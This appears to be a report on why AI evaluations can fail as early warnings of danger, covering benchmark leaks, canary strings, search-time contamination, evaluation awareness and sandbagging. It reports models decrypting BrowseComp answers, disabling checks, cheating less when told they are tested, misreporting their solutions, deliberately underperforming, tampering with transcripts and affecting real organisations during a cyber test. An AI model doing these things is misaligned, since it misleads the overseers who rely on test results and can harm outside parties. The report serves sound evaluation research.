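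Anthropic denies that memorization explains its models' gains. For the Mythos Preview system card, it had a Claude model compare each fix with the original and estimate the probability that the tested model had copied the original, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then rescored the models without the suspicious problems. A deliberately sensitive setting removed 8 to 15% of the problems from each of three SWE-bench tests, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points before any problems were removed.

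This is good evidence that most of the improvement is real, but much weaker evidence that the scores themselves are accurate, because leaks could have raised both models' scores. The filter also depends on recognising copied code, so it would miss a solution that uses a memorised approach but different code. Anthropic concedes that the pattern of results fits Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems. In one case the model developed and tested its own solution and then seemed to recall the original at the end, so even a clear sign of memorisation doesn't prove that the model needed it to solve the problem.

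Evaluators can still learn something from SWE-bench Verified about whether a new model is better than the last one. But a warning threshold of 85% set in 2024 is hard to interpret, because nobody knows what a model scoring 85% would have scored without leaks.

### Where leaks made little difference

People worried about overused tests long before language models. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the main test of image recognition for most of the 2010s, and researchers tuned their systems against the same images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and found that accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

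The ranking of the systems hardly changed on the new images, and each point of improvement on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. If years of tuning had merely fitted systems to the old images, the later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. This suggests that severe overfitting did not cause the 11.7-point drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop to a subtle bias in how the new images were selected. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

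The ImageNet result is reassuring about repeated scoring, but those systems had not trained on the test images. A closer case is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems published in 2021, which had spread across the web by the time most current developers were gathering data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, matched to the old ones in difficulty. The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Several models in the Phi and Mistral families showed consistent signs of overfitting, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed very little. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems also tended to have larger drops in score.

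The leading models already solved nearly all the problems, though, which left little room for a gap. If a model can solve 95% of the problems without having memorized them, perfect memory of the test can add only 5 points. With tests of this size, a difference of less than about 2 points at that level could also be due to chance. GSM1k therefore can't show how much a leak adds when the test is still hard for the model, as a useful warning test should be.

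In a more recent case, Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's training data and found the text of most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers. It then rewrote 100 items so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. Seeing the answers in training had apparently helped them little, although 100 items are too few to rule out an effect of several points.

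Anthropic couldn't run the same check on MMMU-Pro, a test based on exam and textbook questions, because few of its items have an obvious variant of equal difficulty. Anthropic had found many of the test's images in the training data, so it left the score out of the system card.

People treat METR's time-horizon suite as a warning indicator. Of its 228 tasks, 34 have public descriptions and solutions, with a request not to train on them. In March 2026 METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. For most models the 50% horizon moved up or down by 5 to 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

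Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, five long, public machine learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5's success rate had ranged from zero to half. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of those four and 86% of the time on the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR notes that these tasks involve optimising something step by step, which Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tests. It suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

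That explanation is plausible, because removing the public tasks also removes every RE-Bench task. The comparison therefore can't distinguish the effect of a leak from skill at that kind of work. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also fragile. METR found that if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance would have been better. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and move the 50% point towards longer tasks.

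For a warning, the gap is more useful when converted to months. If horizons grow about tenfold a year, as they have recently, they go from 7 hours 11 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes in less than three months. An alarm based on the full suite would therefore go off less than three months early, even if leaked tasks caused the whole difference. At the older pace of threefold a year, it would go off between five and six months early.

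### What a clean comparison looks like

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, introduced a reasoning test with 615 public problems and 205 private ones. They estimated each model's ability separately on the two sets. The two estimates had a correlation of about 0.97 across 47 combinations of model and thinking budget, and no model had a systematic advantage on the public set.

Patel and colleagues kept all 820 problems private until they had tested the models, so none of the models could have seen either set. The result therefore shows how closely two well-matched halves of a test agree when neither has leaked, not whether publication does harm. Evaluators need to know this level of agreement before they can recognise a leak later.

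The median gap between a model's ability estimates from the two halves was about 0.13 logits, the unit of GIM's ability scale, and one gap in 20 was larger than about 0.45. For comparison, several model families gain 0.6 to 0.9 logits when they go from a low thinking budget to a high one. A leak that raised the ability estimate by half as much could therefore go unnoticed in a single model.

Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose gap exceeds twice its standard error, but that rule may raise too many false alarms. The leaderboard gives most abilities a 95% margin of about ±0.05. That implies a standard error of about 0.06 for the gap between sets of 615 and 205 problems, so the limit would be about 0.12. More than half of the models that could not have seen the problems would have exceeded it. A limit based on the gaps observed before publication, such as 0.45, would raise fewer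 false alarms but catch only large leaks.

In every comparison between an old test and a new one, the questions may differ in difficulty or kind as well as in whether they leaked. Recht and colleagues tried hard to match the original images and still ended up with harder ones. The private questions in ArxivRoll were different in kind from the public ones, so its very large gaps are weak evidence about leaks. Small differences in difficulty can easily create a gap of a few points between two sets, or hide one.

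### Canary strings

Developers can remove a test from their training data only if they can recognise it. A canary string is supposed to make the test easy to recognise. The test's creators generate a long random code that appears nowhere else and put it in every file, along with a request not to train on the contents. Developers can then search their data for the code and drop any document that contains it.

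Outsiders can use the same code to check a model. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that can write it out has been exposed to it somewhere. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a more sensitive check that works even if the model can't write out the string. It compares the probability the model assigns to the real string with the probabilities it assigns to random strings of the same form. If the real string ranks as the most probable of a million, chance is a very unlikely explanation. This check needs access to the model's probabilities, though, which developers of closed models don't always provide.

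BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks by hundreds of researchers, made canary strings well known, but they didn't keep it out of training data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) says that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, so OpenAI left the test out of its results. *BIG-Bench Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, later reported that both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the raw version of GPT-4 could write out the BIG-bench string.

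A model that knows the canary string may have learned it from articles and forum threads about contamination that quote it, without having seen the test questions. But the model's knowledge of the string does show that the developer didn't remove every document containing it, which is the only thing developers are asked to do with it.

The opposite error, in which a test leaks without its canary string, is more serious. Someone who copies, translates or paraphrases a question in a blog post usually omits the string, so a developer could filter perfectly for it and still train on the whole test. A canary string also doesn't help when a test consists of material that was already public. SWE-bench could include one in its own files, but not in every copy of Django and its release notes.

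The system also relies on developers' goodwill. A developer that ignores the string gets a higher score than one that filters carefully, and outsiders may never notice. OpenAI now recommends both password-protecting test files and filtering strictly for the strings. A password stops automatic collection by web crawlers, which is probably how most test items get into training data, but it won't stop a developer who wants the questions.

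### Practice that secrecy can't prevent

Comparing scores on old and new test items, or on public and private ones, can't reveal practice on similar tasks, because such practice raises both scores alike.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and stress that it isn't cheating. A developer that knows how people will judge its model can reasonably include exam-style questions in the training data. To measure the effect, they compared more than 50 open models on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on GSM8K. Models released after November 2023 did clearly better than older models trained with the same amount of computation.

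They then gave every model the same extra training on material relevant to the test, and the advantage of the newer models essentially disappeared. On these two tests, several years of apparent gains in performance from the same amount of computation seem to have come largely from this kind of training. The method works because it equalises this training across models rather than trying to prevent it. Outsiders can't easily do the same with closed models, and teaching every model a dangerous skill to compare them fairly would be unwise.

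The time horizon is vulnerable to the same problem. *How to game the METR plot* doesn't accuse developers of training for it, but suggests they have other reasons to work on the same skills. OpenAI, for instance, has been open about improving its coding models at cybersecurity and machine learning tasks, which make up most of METR's tasks in the range of task lengths that mattered in 2025. Horizons may therefore grow faster than abilities that developers care less about, even if METR's tasks never leak.

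Converting scores to hours makes small gains look large. One commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 75% of METR's tasks overall and GPT-5 on about 70%, yet Opus 4.5 had about twice the time horizon. Practice on similar tasks that added 5 percentage points to a model's success rate might therefore double its horizon, a gain that would take more than three months at the recent pace. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the particular curve METR fits to the results. The essay's author accepted this but was more worried about the overlap between METR's topics and developers' priorities.

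Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, shows how far targeting can raise a score without a leak, because users bring their own questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. They also trained a small model on conversations from the arena, which more than doubled its success rate on a related test but didn't improve its score on MMLU. The arena's operators disputed several of the paper's claims. But an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second, while the version Meta released ranked 32nd.

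The arena is an extreme case because it measures what people like, and a chatty style can win votes without much ability. A working program is harder to fake. But some tests for dangerous abilities, such as tests of persuasion, also rely on the judgement of people or models, and those could be just as easy to inflate.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for inflation after a test's release. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest from February 2025, while MATH-500 is an older set of problems that was available before any of the models in the study came out. If both scores follow S-shaped curves as training computation grows, there should be a straight-line relationship between them after a logit transformation, ln(p/(1 − p)). The researchers therefore fitted

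logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if the model came out after the contest, otherwise 0)

A positive γ means that later models do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict. Zhang and colleagues found a positive γ across 90 models, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They conclude that there is no clear sign of inflation, though a modest effect is possible. A p-value of 0.15 is compatible with a true effect more than twice the estimate, so the study is only weak evidence against inflation.

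It also doesn't reliably distinguish leaks from other changes. Later models have had more reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics, which could raise AIME scores more than scores on the easier MATH-500 and so produce a positive γ without any leak. Heavy practice on contest problems of every kind would go undetected if it raised both scores together, because γ would stay at zero.

### An experiment that would settle it

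An experiment would have to separate the effect of leaks from the effect of practice and compare two equally hard sets of problems. Evaluators could write a large batch of new tasks, test existing models on all of them in private, and then publish a random half with solutions. They would also write a second batch that requires the same ability in an unfamiliar form, and publish none of it. A year or so later, they would test new models on both batches.

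Suppose the old models scored 40% on all three sets of tasks, and the new models score 70% on the published half, 62% on the unpublished half and 50% on the unfamiliar tasks. The two halves were split at random, so they are equally hard on average, and leaks added about 8 points. The remaining gain on familiar tasks is 22 points, compared with 10 on unfamiliar ones, so up to 12 points may come from practice. If all 12 do, keeping the tasks secret would remove only 8 of the 20 points of distortion.

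The second comparison is less certain than the first, because models can improve unevenly for reasons other than targeting. The evaluators could test this by giving a few open models equal practice on both kinds of task, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. If the gap between the two scores then disappeared, unequal practice would be the likely cause.

To detect an 8-point leak in a single model reliably, the evaluators would need about 600 tasks in each half if they compared only the two averages. They would need considerably fewer if they knew how hard each task was for the old models, or if they tested many new models. Sets this large are feasible for short questions, but not for tasks that take an expert two days. For those, developers could run a cheaper test by comparing two copies of a small model, one trained with the solutions in its data and one without. The result might not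 carry over to larger models, which usually memorise more from a single pass over a text.

GIM could soon show how much leaks inflate test scores. Patel and colleagues released 615 of its problems in August 2026, kept the other 205 private, and know how far scores on the two sets differed before anyone could train on them. Only models trained since then could have seen the public problems. If 20 such models had independent gaps of the usual size, their average gap would be accurate to within about 0.1 logits, so comparing it with the earlier gap could reveal a leak far too small to detect in any one model. But GIM tests general reasoning in single answers. Someone would have to repeat the comparison with hacking or other long tasks to learn how much publication distorts the tests that matter most for warnings.

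## When the model itself spoils the test

Even if a developer makes no effort to raise a test score, the model taking the test can distort it. If the model has internet access, it may look up the answers and appear more capable than it is. If it recognises the test, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use and appear safer than it is. It might also deliberately fail a test of a dangerous ability. Looked-up answers mostly cause false alarms, but behaving better during a test or failing on purpose can hide a real danger.

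### Looking up the answers

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave three public question sets to three of Perplexity's search agents and recorded every page the agents retrieved (*Search-Time Data Contamination*). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, each agent came across copies of about 3.4% of the questions with their answers on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 2 to 4% on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a dataset that a stranger had uploaded, and submitted that instead.

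Questions whose answers are easy to find might also be easier in general, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the leak adds only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. A difference that small could change which model ranks first, but it would hardly affect an alarm.

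The true effect is probably larger, because this check covered only one website. When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages published before the test, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell, although some of the newer pages may have been legitimately useful. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) also counts weaker leaks, such as a search result whose address names the benchmark, or the article someone used to write the question.

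Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. That protection had failed by early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model inferred that a question might be from a benchmark and began working through the benchmarks it could recall. It ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually identified BrowseComp.

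BrowseComp's answers were encrypted, but the method and the password were in public code. Opus 4.6 wrote a program to decrypt them. When its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, the model found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

Answers reached in unintended ways raised the score only slightly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that an improved check flagged 11 such answers from a team of Claude agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got 8 right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 answers, but only 5 were right on the rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Counting every looked-up answer as a false success would therefore exaggerate the inflation.

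The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test logs for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluator built it. The definition includes cases where the model didn't know it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way. The rates below are minimums.

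| Test | What the models did | Share of logs in which it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (real software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The CVE-Bench cases didn't require finding an answer. In one, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server hang, but it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding.

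These rates come from models released by 2025, and newer models will probably find more ways to cheat. Only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most capable agents in the logs, solved Cybench puzzles by finding answers online. CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, every model tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment that gave models impossible versions of common tests, so any success had to be cheating. In that experiment, more capable models generally cheated more.

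A little cheating can greatly inflate a model's score on the hardest tasks, which evaluators often use to set alarm levels. If a model honestly solves 2% of them and passes another 4.8% by cheating, it scores 6.8%, more than three times what it should.

### What closing the internet costs

Evaluators can prevent most cases of models looking up answers by cutting off internet access. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. But in hacking tests, CAISI lets models install software and visit approved websites, because real hackers read documentation and use online tools.

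Testing a model offline can lower its score by much more than leaked answers would raise it. Search roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's strongest agent on Humanity's Last Exam, and blocking Hugging Face, a source of leaked answers, removed only a small part of that gain. A hacker's AI agent would have internet access, so a low offline score is weak evidence of safety. Evaluators could run the test both online and offline and investigate the tasks that the model solves only online.

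Internet access also puts outsiders at risk. Britain's AI Security Institute challenged Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

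Taking a test offline doesn't help if the answer is already in the test environment. CAISI discovered that it had left the solution to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file, where agents found it. Reading the transcripts afterwards catches many such cases, but a capable enough model might tamper with them. Angulo and colleagues note that investigators found altered transcripts after the July 2026 breakout, and recommend separately monitoring the boundary around a test. They also don't count telling a model not to look for answers as a safeguard, since it works only if the model obeys. CAISI gives such instructions, but checks transcripts to see whether the model followed them.

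### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers can look for it in the model's written reasoning or in its internal activity, and the two methods often give different results. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, but Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the newer model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. He predicted that later models would get better at recognising tests and mention them less.

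The record since then is mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did. Anthropic again found that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, which it didn't always express.

Counts of these remarks can also change for unrelated reasons. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, the model made about 30% more remarks about tests than Opus 4.6, mainly because it refused more requests and phrased its refusals differently.

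Anthropic's internal measurements avoid this problem. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during each conversation in a behavioural audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model made a concrete choice partly because it was treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An earlier figure of about 29% for Mythos Preview counted mere suspicion, so it isn't comparable.

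These figures depend on how well the tools can read a model's internal activity and on the judge's opinion. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that its AI evaluators may share blind spots because most belong to the same family of models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among the limitations of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

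### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Tests can give accurate results even if a model recognises every one, as long as it behaves the same way in real use. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in Opus 4.8 but only modest effects on its behaviour. Cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no information about the size or direction of the effect. The direction isn't obvious, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake might also take risks it would avoid if the consequences were real.

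In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

The 34% may be too low, because the model could have recognised the trap in some runs even without the extra sentence. If it did so in 40% of runs and cheated in 7% of those, it must have cheated in 52% of the rest to reach 34% overall.

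This was a few days' work on one trap, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well, rather than as information about the setting. But another of peralice's results supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 cheated very little in most of the traps in peralice's collection, but it cheated on an ordinary coding task whose grading happened to have exploitable flaws. It also misreported what some of its solutions did, so convincingly that peralice at first thought the graders might be wrong. Peralice now thinks Fable 5.2 exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, which had cheated roughly three times as often in the traps. An evaluator who used only the traps would have reported a large improvement in honesty.

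Anthropic can test for this effect without relying on what a model says. For Opus 4.6, it suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test and repeated its behavioural audits. If the model misbehaves more when it can't tell it is being tested, the ordinary audits understated the problem. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that recognition wasn't distorting the results much at that point. The method works only if researchers have found all the relevant activity and can suppress it without impairing the model in other ways.

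### Failing on purpose

Deliberate underperformance is called "sandbagging". In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) treat sandbagging and behaving well only during tests as forms of AI misbehaviour that developers should cover in their risk reports.

Models have deliberately underperformed on tests in staged experiments. In 2024, Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with a document saying that high scores would lead the developer to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored far lower with the document than without it. This shows that a model can hide an ability when it has a reason to, but not how often a model would do so unprompted, or whether any has done so on a real test of a dangerous ability.

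One precaution is to test several versions of a model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested snapshots from different points in training, including some without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and often used the highest score. This helps when one version holds back, but not when they all do. Picking the highest score also inflates the result slightly, but overestimating a dangerous ability is safer than underestimating it.

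Evaluators can also compare the result with the model's other scores. A model that is excellent at most biology but poor at one dangerous part may be hiding its ability, or its developer may have removed that material from the training data. A little training on the subject can help tell these apart, because a model should recover a hidden ability much faster than it could learn a new one. Anthropic also repeated a test of biology knowledge on Opus 4.6 while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. A higher score would have been a reason to suspect the model was holding back.

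### Which indicators suffer most

A model's ability to recognise tests undermines misbehaviour detectors more than other indicators. Keeping a detector out of training prevents a model from learning to pass that particular test, but a model that can recognise tests in general can still pass one it has never seen. Evidence from ordinary use avoids this problem because there is no test to recognise. However, it arrives only once people are using the model, so it gives less warning.

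A model can't look up the questions in secret and rotating tests if nobody has posted them online. But secrecy doesn't make a test look like real work, and a program that generates hundreds of questions in the same style may make them easier to recognise as tests. Canary tasks have a similar weakness, because a task with no commercial use is almost by definition unlike anything a customer would ask for.

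Pretraining loss is the indicator a model is least likely to spoil, because the evaluator can measure it before the model learns to act as an assistant and without giving the model any way to look things up. A capability index is more vulnerable, because if the model looks up answers on any of the tests the index combines, that distorts the index too.

Defenders of capability tests reply that these problems affect capability tests less than tests of behaviour. Recognising a test doesn't teach a model to hack, but it can make the model stop cheating. The available numbers support this. Opus 4.6 gained about a quarter of a point on BrowseComp from looked-up answers, including any it decrypted, while one sentence about a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating by four-fifths.

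The reply works better for high scores than for low ones. If a model breaks into a test server and the transcript shows that it used the intended flaw, it can hack, whatever it believed about the situation. A low score shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model was trying and had the tools it would have in real use. Most scores on a warning indicator are low, and developers treat those as permission to continue. Evaluators therefore need to check for hidden ability most carefully when a model scores below the alarm level, even though nothing in the result would prompt them to look.

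## Whether indicators have moved before the danger

A score below the alarm level is a good reason to continue only if there will still be time to act when a later model goes above it. Evaluators therefore set the alarm level below the danger level, and the distance between the two is the buffer. Suppose ability doubles every four months and the alarm level is a quarter of the danger level. Ability has to double twice to get from the alarm to the danger, which takes eight months. More generally,

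time to spare = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ alarm level) − testing interval − response time

The testing interval matters because a model can cross the alarm level the day after a test. If evaluators test every three months, they may find out three months late, leaving five months to respond. That is enough time for a developer that needs two months to tighten its security, but not for one that needs six. If Yudkowsky is right that people hesitate even when the signs are clear, the response could take much longer than planned.

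Frequent testing helps less when ability rises in jumps, because each new model can be far ahead of the last. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. That is about 1.3 doublings, so a single release would have used up almost two-thirds of the buffer in the example.

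The same buffer also gives less warning as progress speeds up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The tenfold yearly growth in *METR Time Horizons* implies a doubling time of about 110 days. The last column below gives the alarm level that would have kept the original 420 days of warning.

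| Period | Doubling time | Warning from an alarm at 25% of the danger level | Alarm level needed for 420 days' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 420 days | 25% |
| 2024 | 185 days | 370 days | 21% |
| 2025 | 135 days | 270 days | 12% |
| Early 2026 | 110 days | 220 days | 7% |

An alarm set as low as 7% of the danger level would go off for models that hardly anyone considers dangerous, and a developer would have to start paying for precautions more than a year before it needed them.

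Measurement errors can also use up much of the buffer. METR bases its estimate of how long each task takes people on a few attempts, and sometimes on a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or almost five months at the pace in the example. If the danger lies at a fixed real task length, an alarm meant to give eight months' notice could give only three.

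Evaluators also have to measure the buffer from the right danger. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the report's argument overlooked how AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it. If that acceleration is already dangerous, an alarm set just below full automation leaves no buffer.

### How tests miss a crossing

The lead-time formula assumes that a test always detects a model that is above the alarm level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, drop that assumption. They put danger on a single scale, y, and give the tests at each level a sensitivity, r(y), which is the rate at which they reveal that a model has reached that level. Evaluators report the highest level that any test reveals. If a model's true level is y_t, the chance that they miss its crossing of a threshold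 y* is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

A test can show that a model has crossed the threshold only if its difficulty lies between the threshold and the model's true level. A model could pass an easier test without having crossed the threshold, and it would fail a harder one.

In Bova and colleagues' main example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. They compare sensitive tests with tests a quarter as sensitive, then examine what happens if evaluators do little testing above level 6.

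| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if they do detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive at all levels | Almost none | 0.5 steps |
| A quarter as sensitive at all levels | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Sensitive up to level 6, weak above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| A quarter as sensitive up to level 6, weak above | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

Many of the slow detections have become misses in the last row, so its shorter delay is not an improvement. If the threshold lies above the level where testing drops off, evaluators miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

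The same formula applies to the eight-month buffer if each doubling counts as one unit of danger. With a sensitivity of 2 per unit, the tests would have a 98% chance of detecting a crossing before the danger arrived. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance would be 63%, and with 0.1, the value that Bova and colleagues use for weak testing, it would be 18%.

They conclude that evaluators should divide a limited budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests of more severe dangers. Evaluators who test only near the current level fall further behind as models improve, because they base each new set of tests on estimates that are already too low. Testing only around a distant threshold hides the trend towards it, so evaluators may assume they have plenty of time. Evaluators who start late need to spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting the danger.

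Competition can make these problems worse. Bova and colleagues simulate developers that fund good tests at first and then cut back as competition intensifies. The early spending improves estimates of danger for a while, but the estimates suddenly fall far behind the actual danger at about the time models reach the threshold. Accurate estimates for weaker models could therefore create false confidence.

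The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out false alarms. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that the sensitivity of real tests would be hard to work out. But whatever the exact values, an alarm needs good tests above its own level, and evaluators are likely to put off writing those tests while every model still fails them.

### What a failed test shows

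Developers usually test for a danger with proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler than the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that failing a proxy task shows a model is safe only if any model that could do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. For instance, a model that can't write an attack program might buy one. Evaluators must also have thought of every important route to harm and drawn out the model's full ability.

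The last assumption has failed badly at least once. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws. After researchers at Project Naptime built better software around the same model, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. An alarm level of 50% would have seemed far off after the first result, but the model would have passed it by a wide margin without any new training.

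A warning about future models also assumes that the precursor comes before the danger, and that the gap between them is longer than the interval between tests. Anthropic's original safety policy and Google DeepMind's framework both discussed a safety buffer of this kind, and OpenAI's framework implicitly relied on one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a method for predicting the size of the gap, or even for showing that it exists. If a single advance produces both the precursor and the dangerous ability, they arrive together, and testing more often doesn't help.

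They think developers may be able to justify such assumptions for misuse, because evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at finding what a model can do. They are much more pessimistic about AI acting on its own, because it could use methods no evaluator had considered.

Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, developers would publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, outside experts would review both, and development would stop if the reasons were inadequate. They say that many of the assumptions can't be justified well today, so a strict version of this rule would probably halt work on the most advanced models. Regulators who don't want that could still require developers to publish their assumptions and reasons. For example, a developer might state that no model will complete a full network attack before it passes a certain easier test. If a later model proved the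 developer wrong, that would help show how much warning the test gives.

### What the hacking tests showed before Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests into one index to find out whether the model was a leap. Most of the tests measure exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

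Earlier indicators had shown AI hacking ability rising before Claude Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tracked this ability since 2023, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. IAPS's policy brief *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says that models showed sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 brought a notable jump in February 2026. Anyone who followed the tests had at least a year of general warning, but Mythos Preview came only about two months after that jump.

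The indicators were much less useful for timing. On the earlier trend, a model with Mythos Preview's score was due around November. If evaluators had set an alarm level to give eight months' notice at the trend's pace, they would have got about one month. Across Epoch AI's confidence interval, the result ranges from five months' notice to an alarm five months after the event. An alarm triggered by a steeper trend would hardly have helped, because one model isn't enough to show whether the trend has become steeper.

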